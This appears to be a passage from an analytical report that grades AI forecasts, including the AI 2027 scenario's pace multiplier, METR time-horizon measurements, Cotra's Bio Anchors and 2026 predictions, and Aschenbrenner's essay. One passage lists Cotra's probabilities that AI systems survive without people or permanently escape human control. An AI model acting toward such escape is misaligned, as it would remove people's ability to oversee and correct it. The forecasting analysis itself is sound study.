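METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A pace multiplier that counts doublings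 would overstate progress in the first case. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, Fithian's curve is close to METR's straight line.

Long horizons are hard to measure. METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But it had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

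METR's limit is a problem for the scenario's next round of grades. The AI 2027 team's April 2025 model, set to match the storyline, implies an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) at the end of 2026, which is 7.5 times the limit. The team's newer model, also set to match the storyline, implies about a year, which is about 17 times as long. METR's tasks can't confirm either prediction.

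### Working out one multiplier

The authors describe their method in four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete trajectory of how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the trajectory and, if so, estimate how fast they are moving along it.
4. Adjust forecasts to be faster or slower by the same proportion.

SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems used in the 2025 survey, illustrates the third step. The scenario started from 72% and predicted 85% by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points. AI Futures Project found that the best actual score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points. The multiplier is 2.5 ÷ 13, or about 0.2. Measuring the gains by the logarithm of the odds gives 0.16, so the choice of scale hardly matters here. Respondents to the 2025 survey were also too optimistic about this test.

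Another way to calculate a multiplier is to compare how long the scenario and reality took to reach the same level. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the storyline, valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI reached that figure in October. It took about six months instead of two or three, so the pace was between a third and a half. For SWE-bench Verified, this method gives only an upper limit, because the record was 80.9% at the end of 2025, still short of the scenario's level. After nine months, models had not made a gain that took at most five months in the scenario, so the pace was below about 0.55.

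In the fourth step, the authors stretch the time between the scenario's publication in April 2025 and each later event. An event at date D in the scenario moves to 2025.25 + (D − 2025.25) ÷ p, where p is the pace of progress relative to the scenario. At the 65% pace they reported in February 2026, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence, which fills 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They shifted this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and staff to slow.

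### Combining fifteen predictions

The 65% summarises 15 individual predictions, which the authors also combined in other ways. Averaging first within categories such as compute, then across categories, gives 58% to 66%. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The table applies the date formula to each figure, without the adjustment for slower growth.

| Method | Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
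|---|---|---|---|
| Categories, lowest figure | 0.58 | April 2028 | end of 2029 |
| Categories, highest figure | 0.66 | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| Mean of single predictions | 0.75 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| Median of single predictions | 0.84 | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The choice of average alone moves the start of the takeoff by 11 months. The authors prefer to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which they consider less central than what AI can do with it. Compute growth was mostly on pace, so giving it nearly half the weight raises the overall result. Their reasoning seems right, but under this method a category with one very uncertain estimate can count as much as all seven compute predictions together.

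The time horizon grade depends on which published curve the grader uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a typical trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is probably better for grading the public record, since readers saw the erroneous curve. To judge whether the authors understood the trend, 1.04 is probably better, because the corrected curve is closer to what they meant.

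The worst grade was for uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software research at AI companies. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI's progress and effects, called uplift the most important part of the forecast and pointed out that its grade was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that uplift had grown at about the rate he and his coauthors expected, but from a lower starting point than they had believed.

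Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose AI 2027 had estimated in April 2025 that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.3, and had predicted 1.6 by the end of the year. Later evidence shows that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.35. Uplift grew by 0.3, as predicted. But if the grader keeps the original starting point, the gain is only 1.35 − 1.3 = 0.05, and the multiplier is 0.05 ÷ 0.3, or 0.17. With the corrected starting point of 1.05, the multiplier is 1.

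Part of the real correction came from a METR experiment, published after the scenario, in which experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that the resulting grade was "arguably" too harsh. The grade is a fair measure of the level of uplift but a poor measure of the pace. If the total is an average of five equally weighted categories, replacing 0.17 with 1 would raise it by 17 percentage points, more than the gap between 66% and 75%.

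### The August regrading

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Their formula dates the scenario's Automated Coder milestone to the start of 2027, and their single figure of 75% moves it to mid-2027. The superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, arrives in March 2027 in the scenario and would arrive around November 2027 at that pace.

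Some of the rise since February reflects real events. Lifland wrote on Second Thoughts that company revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and that valuations were now about on trend, near the scenario's figure of $1 trillion for April 2026. In February, the grade for valuations was 44%.

The later grading also covered different predictions. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, and left out the computing budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but the mid-2025 benchmarks included one of the scenario's clearest misses. If SWE-bench Verified was one of the 15 predictions in February, dropping it alone would have raised their mean from 0.75 to 0.79. Dropping the compute predictions may have had the opposite effect, since compute had been mostly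 on pace. Because the 65% and the 75% are based on different sets of predictions, the difference between them overstates or understates the acceleration by an unknown amount.

AI 2027's largest error in August was on public salience, or how much the public thinks about AI. The survey its authors had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. The survey may have been a poor measure, but choosing a new one after seeing the result can make almost any prediction look better.

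### Grading the words

The scenario also makes many predictions without numbers, and the authors judged most of those for 2025 to be on pace. For example, they marked as largely correct their predictions that AI agents advertised as personal assistants would struggle to get widespread use and that coding agents would work more independently. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the real lead to be at most two months. They gave themselves little credit for a correct passage about training AI to follow a written specification, since that was already happening when they published the scenario.

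They were harder on the section for mid-2026, which they called "more of a miss". In the storyline, the Chinese government has by then merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a priority, but they saw no sign of this. They also doubted that leading companies had reached the level of security the scenario described. But the scenario had put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, close to the gap of about seven months that an analysis found.

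Judgments like these leave the grader a lot of discretion. One reader asked how the authors could grade a prediction about the leading company's advantage without saying which company was in the lead. Another pointed out that "frequently" updated models could mean monthly releases or daily retraining.

Outside graders have reached similar conclusions by other methods. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described the scenario as about a month too fast. The effect on later dates depends on whether the delay stays constant or grows. If it stays at one month, events due in January 2027 will happen in February. If progress instead takes five months for every four in the scenario, a pace of 0.8, those events will happen in about June.

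Someone with no connection to the authors tracks 53 of the scenario's predictions and, about a year after publication, counted 27 as confirmed (14), ahead (3) or on track (10). Of the rest, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable.

| Predictions included | Share confirmed, ahead or on track |
|---|---|
| All 53 | 51% |
| Without those not yet testable | 61% |
| Without those or "emerging" ones | 87% |

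The 51% is therefore a poor summary, because it counts predictions that nobody could check yet as failures. The 87% is probably too high, since some of the "emerging" predictions may turn out to be behind. The count also gives easy predictions as much weight as hard ones.

The tracker's keeper noticed that predictions about risk tended to come true earlier than predictions about capabilities. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. In the scenario, AI gains this ability in early 2027, so it arrived at nearly twice the predicted pace, although most of the capability predictions were running late.

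### November's surprise

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) identified one measure on which reality was ahead of the scenario, which was how much AI was speeding up AI progress. The update drew on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. Reality had reached that level 19 months after the scenario was published, instead of the 24 months in the storyline, so on this measure it was moving about 1.3 times as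 fast as the scenario.

That differs sharply from the 17% grade for uplift in February. Uplift covers only software research, while the November figure covers overall progress, but the authors had considered both to be signs of AI speeding up its own development.

The November result also allows a rare test of the authors' probabilities. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model's forecasts, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. If that speed-up is real, the forecast has a Brier score above 0.92 and a log score above 4.6 bits, almost as bad as the superforecasters' scores on the Olympiad gold medal. The storyline was 19 months old but off by only five months, so at least on this measure, the authors had moved from their own story to a worse forecast.

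There are good reasons to be cautious about the result. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the total speed-up were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI would account for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration.

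Lifland and colleagues nevertheless revised their forecasts a lot. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and they see a 35% to 65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He adds that forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, because the companies had already been describing their own pace.

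Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches nearly the opposite verdict using a different measure of AI's abilities. OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their AI systems complete in real work at the companies. Naam finds that the original scenario's time horizons at an 80% success rate are more than 100 times longer than those in either company's data. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the scenario as a forecast of METR's measure, because METR uses tidy tasks that a program can mark. But it's a serious objection to using the scenario's time horizons to predict when AI can take over whole jobs.

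### The same record under other rules

The main milestone dates are still open in December 2026, since the storyline's superhuman coder isn't due until March 2027. The August distributions for Automated Coder don't yet separate co-authors Kokotajlo and Lifland either, because Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is January 2027 and Lifland's is June 2027. If Automated Coder hasn't arrived by the start of 2027, each will lose about 0.15 bits or less under the cut-off log score.

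If a forecast counts as a hit when it falls within a set margin, the scenario's results depend on the margin. Its prediction for SWE-bench Verified was 10.5 points too high, just outside a ten-point margin. Its revenue forecast for OpenAI was about $2 billion too low, a hit under any reasonable margin. OpenAI reached the predicted $500 billion valuation four months late, which is a hit if the margin is six months but a miss if it is three.

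Direction scores make the scenario look good if they measure change from the day it came out, because almost everything it predicted would rise did rise. The 2025 survey is a stricter reference point. The scenario predicted more revenue for OpenAI alone than the survey's median respondent expected for three companies together, and revenue was far above the survey's figure.

The grades can also be compared with Kokotajlo's and Lifland's own medians by reversing the date formula to find the pace each median implied. Kokotajlo's median, which put the start of an intelligence explosion in 2028 instead of at the beginning of 2027, implied a pace of 0.47 to 0.64. Lifland's 2030 median for the superhuman coder implied 0.34 to 0.41. The February grade of 0.58 to 0.66 overlapped the top of Kokotajlo's range and was well above Lifland's. The August grade of 0.7 to 0.9 was above both ranges, which makes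 the scenario look too fast and both medians look too late.

### What the multiplier leaves out

The pace multiplier does not penalize overconfidence. Two people who published the same scenario would get the same grade, even if one was certain of it and the other gave it a 5% chance. If Alexander was right to call it an 80th percentile fast scenario, there was an 80% chance that reality would be slower, so a multiplier below 1 was the expected result and is little evidence against the forecasters' judgment.

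The multiplier also measures speed rather than accuracy. On SWE-bench Verified, a scenario that predicted a gain of only one point would have a multiplier of 2.5, and one that predicted no gain would have no multiplier, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. An average can also hide mistakes, since multipliers of 0.2 and 1.8 average to 1. The method needs a trajectory with a starting point and intermediate values, so it can't grade Christiano and Yudkowsky's probabilities or a survey's median date.

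The authors claim only that it tracks the scenario, and they call it an additional method of forecasting, alongside models based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. In August, Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier by only one month because of it. He was struck that the methods gave similar dates for Automated Coder, although the authors acknowledge in a footnote that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the inputs.

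The hardest question is whether the pace of progress so far is evidence about the takeoff. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 combines two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and another in which it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. In the reader's view, getting the first right doesn't show that the second is right, especially if AI still struggles with the untidy parts of people's jobs. The post itself argued that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a slower, more complicated future make similar predictions until AI is very advanced. Lifland disagreed. He expects evidence to separate the two views before then, though he thinks people will need to interpret it carefully.

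Both sides have a point. Multiplying every remaining date by the same factor assumes that the second story will run late in proportion to the first, and nothing in the 2025 record tests that assumption. The November estimate is more relevant to it because it concerns AI speeding up AI research. But as Tadepalli points out, the estimate does not cover how quickly an AI that is superhuman at research would become superhuman at everything else, which is where many sceptics expect the delay.

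| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone date | open; superhuman coder due in March 2027 in the storyline, 2030 in Lifland's median | nothing yet |
| Pace multiplier, February 2026 | 0.58 to 0.66 by category; mean 0.75 and median 0.84 over single predictions | gains close to the storyline's, on whichever measures carry most weight |
| Pace multiplier, August 2026 | 0.7 to 0.9 | the same, without the mid-2025 benchmarks |
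| Pace multiplier, AI-driven acceleration, November 2026 | about 1.3 | expecting AI to speed up AI research early |
| Threshold | revenue hit; SWE-bench Verified just misses a ten-point margin; valuation depends on the margin | being roughly right, with the margin deciding close cases |
| Direction, against the authors' medians | by the August grade, progress faster than Kokotajlo or Lifland expected | telling a faster story than they believed |
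| Distribution, acceleration by November 2026 | storyline gave none; the authors' August model gave under 4%, for at least 4.6 bits | leaving room for a sudden speed-up |
| Outside tracker's count | 27 of 53, or 27 of the 31 with a clear status | any prediction that came true, easy or hard |

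## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts from 2020 to 2026

Ajeya Cotra has made several forecasts over six years, so she can be graded on very different kinds of prediction. In 2020, as an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In December 2024 she answered AI Digest's survey about 2025, and in January 2026 she published forecasts for the year ahead, covering both numbers and concrete tasks. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

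### An estimate built on the brain

Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, treats computing power as the main limit on AI progress. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and in what year a developer could afford that much.

GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. Nobody knew how many FLOP a transformative AI would need, so Cotra made six estimates based on biology and gave each a weight. Three assume that the AI needs as much processing power as the human brain, and differ in how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has improved the AI.

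| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a human brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | up to about 17 minutes of experience per test | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | brain-like power, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
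| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | everything that animals' nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were far too low.

For the second question, she assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years. She expected spending on the largest training run to rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these assumptions gave about an 8% chance that a transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. When she shared the work in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called the estimates "very much in flux".

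### Good inputs and a late date

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, Scott Alexander graded each input to Ajeya Cotra's model. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the inputs in Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander thinks most of the report card applies to Cotra's model too. Cotra and Davidson both came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the data centre boom. But they expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the measured rate was 200%.

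Multiplying computation by algorithmic efficiency gives "effective compute". Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it grew 10.7-fold. If we count how many inputs the forecast got right, it scores two out of three. But over five years, 30% annual growth compounds to a 3.7-fold gain and 200% to a 243-fold gain, so the forecast of algorithmic progress would be too low by a factor of about 65.

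Alexander puts the distance between GPT-3 and a transformative AI at about twelve factors of ten. Covering that distance takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, ending in 2042, and 12 years at 10.7-fold growth, ending in 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because her assumptions imply that growth slows to between 2.4-fold and 2.6-fold a year after 2025.

Crox's rerun of Davidson's model gave 2030, but the measured growth rates alone moved the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from a new estimate of how much AI research the systems of 2024 could already do, which cut the computation needed for full automation by almost four orders of magnitude. Alexander therefore gives the rest of the model too much credit when he concludes from the rerun that correcting two inputs is enough to produce a forecast that looks accurate today.

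Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because she thought narrow tasks with clear tests might exaggerate progress. Later research found that progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks, such as advancing the frontier, than on easy ones. Using the study's figure unchanged would have closed less than a third of the gap, measured in doublings. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

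Some inputs to Cotra's forecasts can't be graded. She estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a reader's point that most of these comparisons had little to do with 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. The inputs that did well were those with a measured trend to extend.

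### Only the answer counts

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* rejects this way of grading. It argues that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Cotra's was bad and Eliezer Yudkowsky's much better. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody could derive a good date from quantities nobody understood. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky also expected AI before 2050 because either deep learning would pay off quickly or researchers would find something better.

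The two sides disagree about why the date was wrong. Alexander thinks that progress has been as smooth and measurable as Cotra assumed, and that one bad number threw off the result. According to the rebuttal, the method was at fault, because multiplying rough guesses works when each is off by a factor of two or so, but not when one of them has no connection to the truth. Its main example is the evolution anchor, which counts the computation of ancient animals as if they were all nematode worms. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. This shows that the nematode assumption had little effect on the date, but not that the remaining anchor is sound.

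They also disagree about "test-time compute", the practice since 2024 of letting an AI compute for longer before it answers. The rebuttal treats it as the kind of change that Yudkowsky had predicted. Alexander considers it too small to explain an error of this size. A reader of the rebuttal agreed with Alexander, arguing that the extra computing soon costs more than hiring a person and so adds little to long-run growth.

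The arrival date of transformative AI is still unknown, whoever is right about Cotra's method. Critics are comparing her forecast of the 2050s with the dates that other forecasters now favour, which Alexander puts between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Steinhardt similarly graded the risk tournament against Metaculus. If no transformative AI is affordable by the end of 2026, Cotra loses at most 0.12 bits under the cut-off log score. If one arrives before 2030, she loses 3.6 bits for having given that outcome 8%, the same as Christiano lost for giving 8% to the Olympiad gold medal, and her median will be more than 20 years too late.

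Cotra's later forecast would do better. *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports that she moved her median a decade earlier after two years, and a reader there quoted her chance of transformative AI by 2030 as about 15%. The new median would halve the date error, and the 15% probability would reduce the log score to 2.7 bits.

The log score also reflects the report's overconfidence, which the date error does not measure. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the report was overconfident because it treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single values. Using ranges would have put more probability on early dates, even if the median had stayed at 2052.

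### Third place with a large miss

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that her forecasts for 2025 had overestimated scores on nearly every test except FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record about a week after she answered. She also somewhat overestimated public concern about technology. She forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined revenue of $17 billion, but the total was about $30.5 billion. She still finished third on the survey's leaderboard.

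A forecaster can miss by a lot and still rank well because the leaderboard compares respondents with each other. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent expected revenue of $16 billion, so Cotra's forecast, though far off, was still $1 billion closer than the median. The benchmark questions may have helped her in the same way. On Cybench, the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. Anyone who guessed too high beat the median, because the scale ends at 100% and their error could be at most 18 points. Most respondents also overestimated public concern.

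The better of the two excuses Cotra considered for her revenue forecast is that the survey's starting figure was too low. Applying her multiple to the corrected $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, and the outcome would have been 1.3 times her forecast instead of 1.8 times. Her other excuse was that she had misread the question as asking for total revenue in 2025, which did come to about $17 billion. But she then realised that she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure, so the misreading made no difference.

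### Five numbers for 2026

In the same article, Cotra published five median forecasts for the end of 2026 and gave a range from her 20th to her 80th percentile for four of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 37 tests into one figure.

| Quantity | Starting value | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% time horizon reported by METR | 4 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours | 24 hours | too long to measure, perhaps 40 hours |
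| Annualized December revenue of the three companies | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | −10 | +4 | +8 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | none | 169 | none |

Two of her medians are baseline forecasts. The index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so 169 continues the trend, and +4 is nearly "no change". If these forecasts prove accurate, that would show that the baseline was good, and her skill score against it would be about zero. Scoring the index also requires choosing a version, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that it moved the index to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026.

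Cotra's revenue forecast is inconsistent. She described $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the starting value, and five times would be about $150 billion. If December's figure is near $150 billion, her forecast will be too low when graded on the dollar amount but about right when graded on the multiple.

Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was the first to look wrong. Cotra, who was working at METR by March, explained her reasoning on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026). The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little because recent progress might be faster. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. She concluded that AI agents would probably not still be failing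 half of all 24-hour tasks after another ten months, and guessed that the true horizon would be over 100 hours at the end of the year.

A direction score rates her January forecast "too slow" whether the horizon ends the year at 30 hours or 100, but her range distinguishes between the two outcomes. If we fit a bell curve to the logarithm of her three published figures, 30 hours falls at the 64th percentile, which is an ordinary result. An outcome of 40 hours or more had a 20% chance, for a penalty of 2.3 bits. An outcome of 100 hours or more had about a 1% chance, for a penalty of 6.7 bits, which is worse than the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad gold medal. So if her March guess is right, her January distribution was badly wrong, not just "a bit conservative".

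METR may not be able to determine which it was, because more than three quarters of Cotra's distribution lay above 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements. She allowed for this by setting her 80th percentile at a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely.

### Ten tasks

In each of five areas, Cotra also chose an easier task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and a harder one that she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) published her grades in August. She worked them out with help from Fable, an Anthropic AI model, and Sol, an OpenAI one.

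| Task | Probability | Cotra's view on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a ten-year-old | 80% | done; Claude Fable finished one in about 50 hours |
| Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | 80% | done; several AI systems had perfect scores |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel from a short prompt | 80% | probably possible |
| Organise a child's birthday party | 80% | unclear |
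| Make a coherent four-minute video from a short prompt | 80% | close, but no good example |
| Play Slay the Spire 2, a card game, like a top player | 20% | not yet; 0 wins in 21 runs at a low difficulty |
| Organise a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | clearly not |
| Make a festival-quality short film from a short prompt | 20% | not yet |
| Make an excellent long text adventure or visual novel | 20% | clearly not |
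| Write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theory journal | 20% | ambiguous, but "beaten in spirit" |

The mathematics forecast is ambiguous because of the word "write". By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and proof-checking software had confirmed them. Several people objected that the agents could not yet explain such results well enough to produce a publishable paper alone. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes the case "in spirit" much stronger, but a proof made with AI doesn't show that an AI wrote a paper from scratch.

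AI has also made progress in film. The State of AI Report (2026), a yearly review of the field, notes that *Thanksgiving Day*, a short made with significant use of AI, won the public vote at Frame Forward. Cotra's forecast requires a film made from a one-paragraph prompt, and nothing indicates that this one was.

Each of the ten forecasts has a Brier score of 0.04 if the likelier outcome occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't, so the rulings on the doubtful tasks greatly affect the overall score.

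| How the ten tasks could resolve | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| All the 80% tasks done, none of the 20% tasks | 0.04 | 0.32 bits |
| One surprise in each group, as her probabilities imply | 0.16 | 0.72 bits |
| Only Pokémon and the Olympiad problem done | 0.22 | 0.92 bits |
| Those two and the mathematics paper done | 0.28 | 1.12 bits |

A forecast of 50% on everything would get a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 1 bit. In the last two rows, whether she did better or worse than that depends on the ruling on one mathematics paper.

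### Grading before the year is over

A forecast that something will not happen in 2026 can fail on any day of the year but can succeed only when the year ends, so as of 5 December none of Cotra's forecasts of this kind has succeeded. Her time horizon forecast has the same problem, because the longest horizon reported so far can't fall. In March, a grader could have found that her forecast of 24 hours was too low, but not that it was too high. Regrading a batch of forecasts early therefore turns up evidence of underestimation first, even if the forecaster has no bias.

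Cotra judged in August that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. If AI was equally likely to complete each task on any day from her forecast to the end of the year, her probabilities implied about three successes by 13 August, when 60% of that period had passed. About 2.4 of these would be among the five easier tasks and 0.6 among the harder ones. AI actually had two clear successes, or four if the visual novel and the mathematics paper count, which is close to her forecast. Four by August would be fast if she expected most successes late in the year, as AI improved, but she gave no month-by-month probabilities.

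The mathematics paper shows most clearly how a direction score and a distribution score can treat one result differently. Cotra called it unlikely, so a grader who counts it as done can say that she was too slow again, as the title of her March article, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suggests. But she gave 20% to each of five hard tasks, so one success is the expected result. If the other four remain undone on 31 December, her forecasts for that group will be perfectly calibrated. It would take several more surprises in the same direction to show that 20% was too low.

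Cotra didn't raise her probabilities for larger events in proportion to the early successes, as the AI 2027 team does with its pace multiplier. She had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026, 5% that one AI would outdo the top human expert in every field, 2.5% that AI systems could survive without people, and 0.5% that they would permanently escape human control. If none of these happens, she will lose a total of 0.27 bits on the four forecasts. If AI did take over nearly all AI research, her loss on that forecast alone would be 3.3 bits.

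| Rule | Verdict | What the rule rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of inputs, 2020 report | spending and price close; algorithmic progress 30% a year against 200% | extending measured trends |
| Date error, 2020 report | open; more than 20 years too late if transformative AI arrives before 2030 | an early median |
| Log score, 2020 report, for arrival before 2030 | 3.6 bits, or 2.7 for her 2022 revision | probability on early dates |
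| Point error, 2025 revenue | $13.5 billion too low | expecting very fast growth |
| Leaderboard, 2025 survey | third of 413 | smaller errors than other people's |
| Direction, 2026 time horizon | probably too low | any higher median |
| Distribution, 2026 time horizon | 2.3 bits for 40 hours or more, 6.7 for 100 or more | leaving room for a sudden jump |
| Brier score, ten tasks | open; 0.04 to 0.28 in the cases above | lenient rulings on the easier tasks and strict ones on the harder |
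| Calibration, five 20% tasks | exact if the mathematics paper is the only one done | one surprise in five |

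## Counting hits and misses: Situational Awareness and the State of AI Report

Cotra gave a percentage probability for each of her ten tasks, but most people who write about the future of AI just state that something will happen by a certain date, and readers later decide whether it did. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* and the yearly State of AI Report both contain long lists of such predictions. Neither gives probabilities, so graders count hits and misses. Calculations in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

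### Dated claims in an essay

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to align AI systems much smarter than people, until OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He published the 165-page essay that June. Fortune (2025) writes that he meant it as a counterpart to George Kennan's "Long Telegram", which alerted American officials to the Soviet threat.

He forecast by extending trends. In the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that the computing power used to train the best AI systems was growing about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. He thought better algorithms were adding the same again. Most of his dated forecasts about money and hardware come from a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*.

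| Claim | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI "cracks" GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions | within "the next generation or two" of models | done; 94.3% by May 2026, against about 80% for PhDs in the field |
| World investment in AI of about $500 billion a year | about 2026 | probably met |
| One big technology company earns AI revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year | mid-2026 | disputed |
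| AI can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | 2027 | open |
| The US government takes AI development into a national project | 2027 or 2028 | open |
| One training cluster costs more than $1 trillion and uses 100 gigawatts | about 2030 | open |

The investment claim held up well. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $226 billion on capital projects in 2024, and their forecasts for 2026 total $755 billion. Some of that money has nothing to do with AI, so the total can't be compared directly with Aschenbrenner's $500 billion. But the forecasts imply 3.3-fold growth in two years, the same as his predicted rise from $150 billion to $500 billion.

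The level of confidence in Situational Awareness is harder to judge. The essay calls human-level AI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", then says later in the chapter that "we are on course" for it, and then that "the error bars are large". If "strikingly plausible" means 30% and "on course" means 80%, and no such AI exists by the end of 2027, the forecast's Brier score is 0.09 on the first reading and 0.64 on the second.

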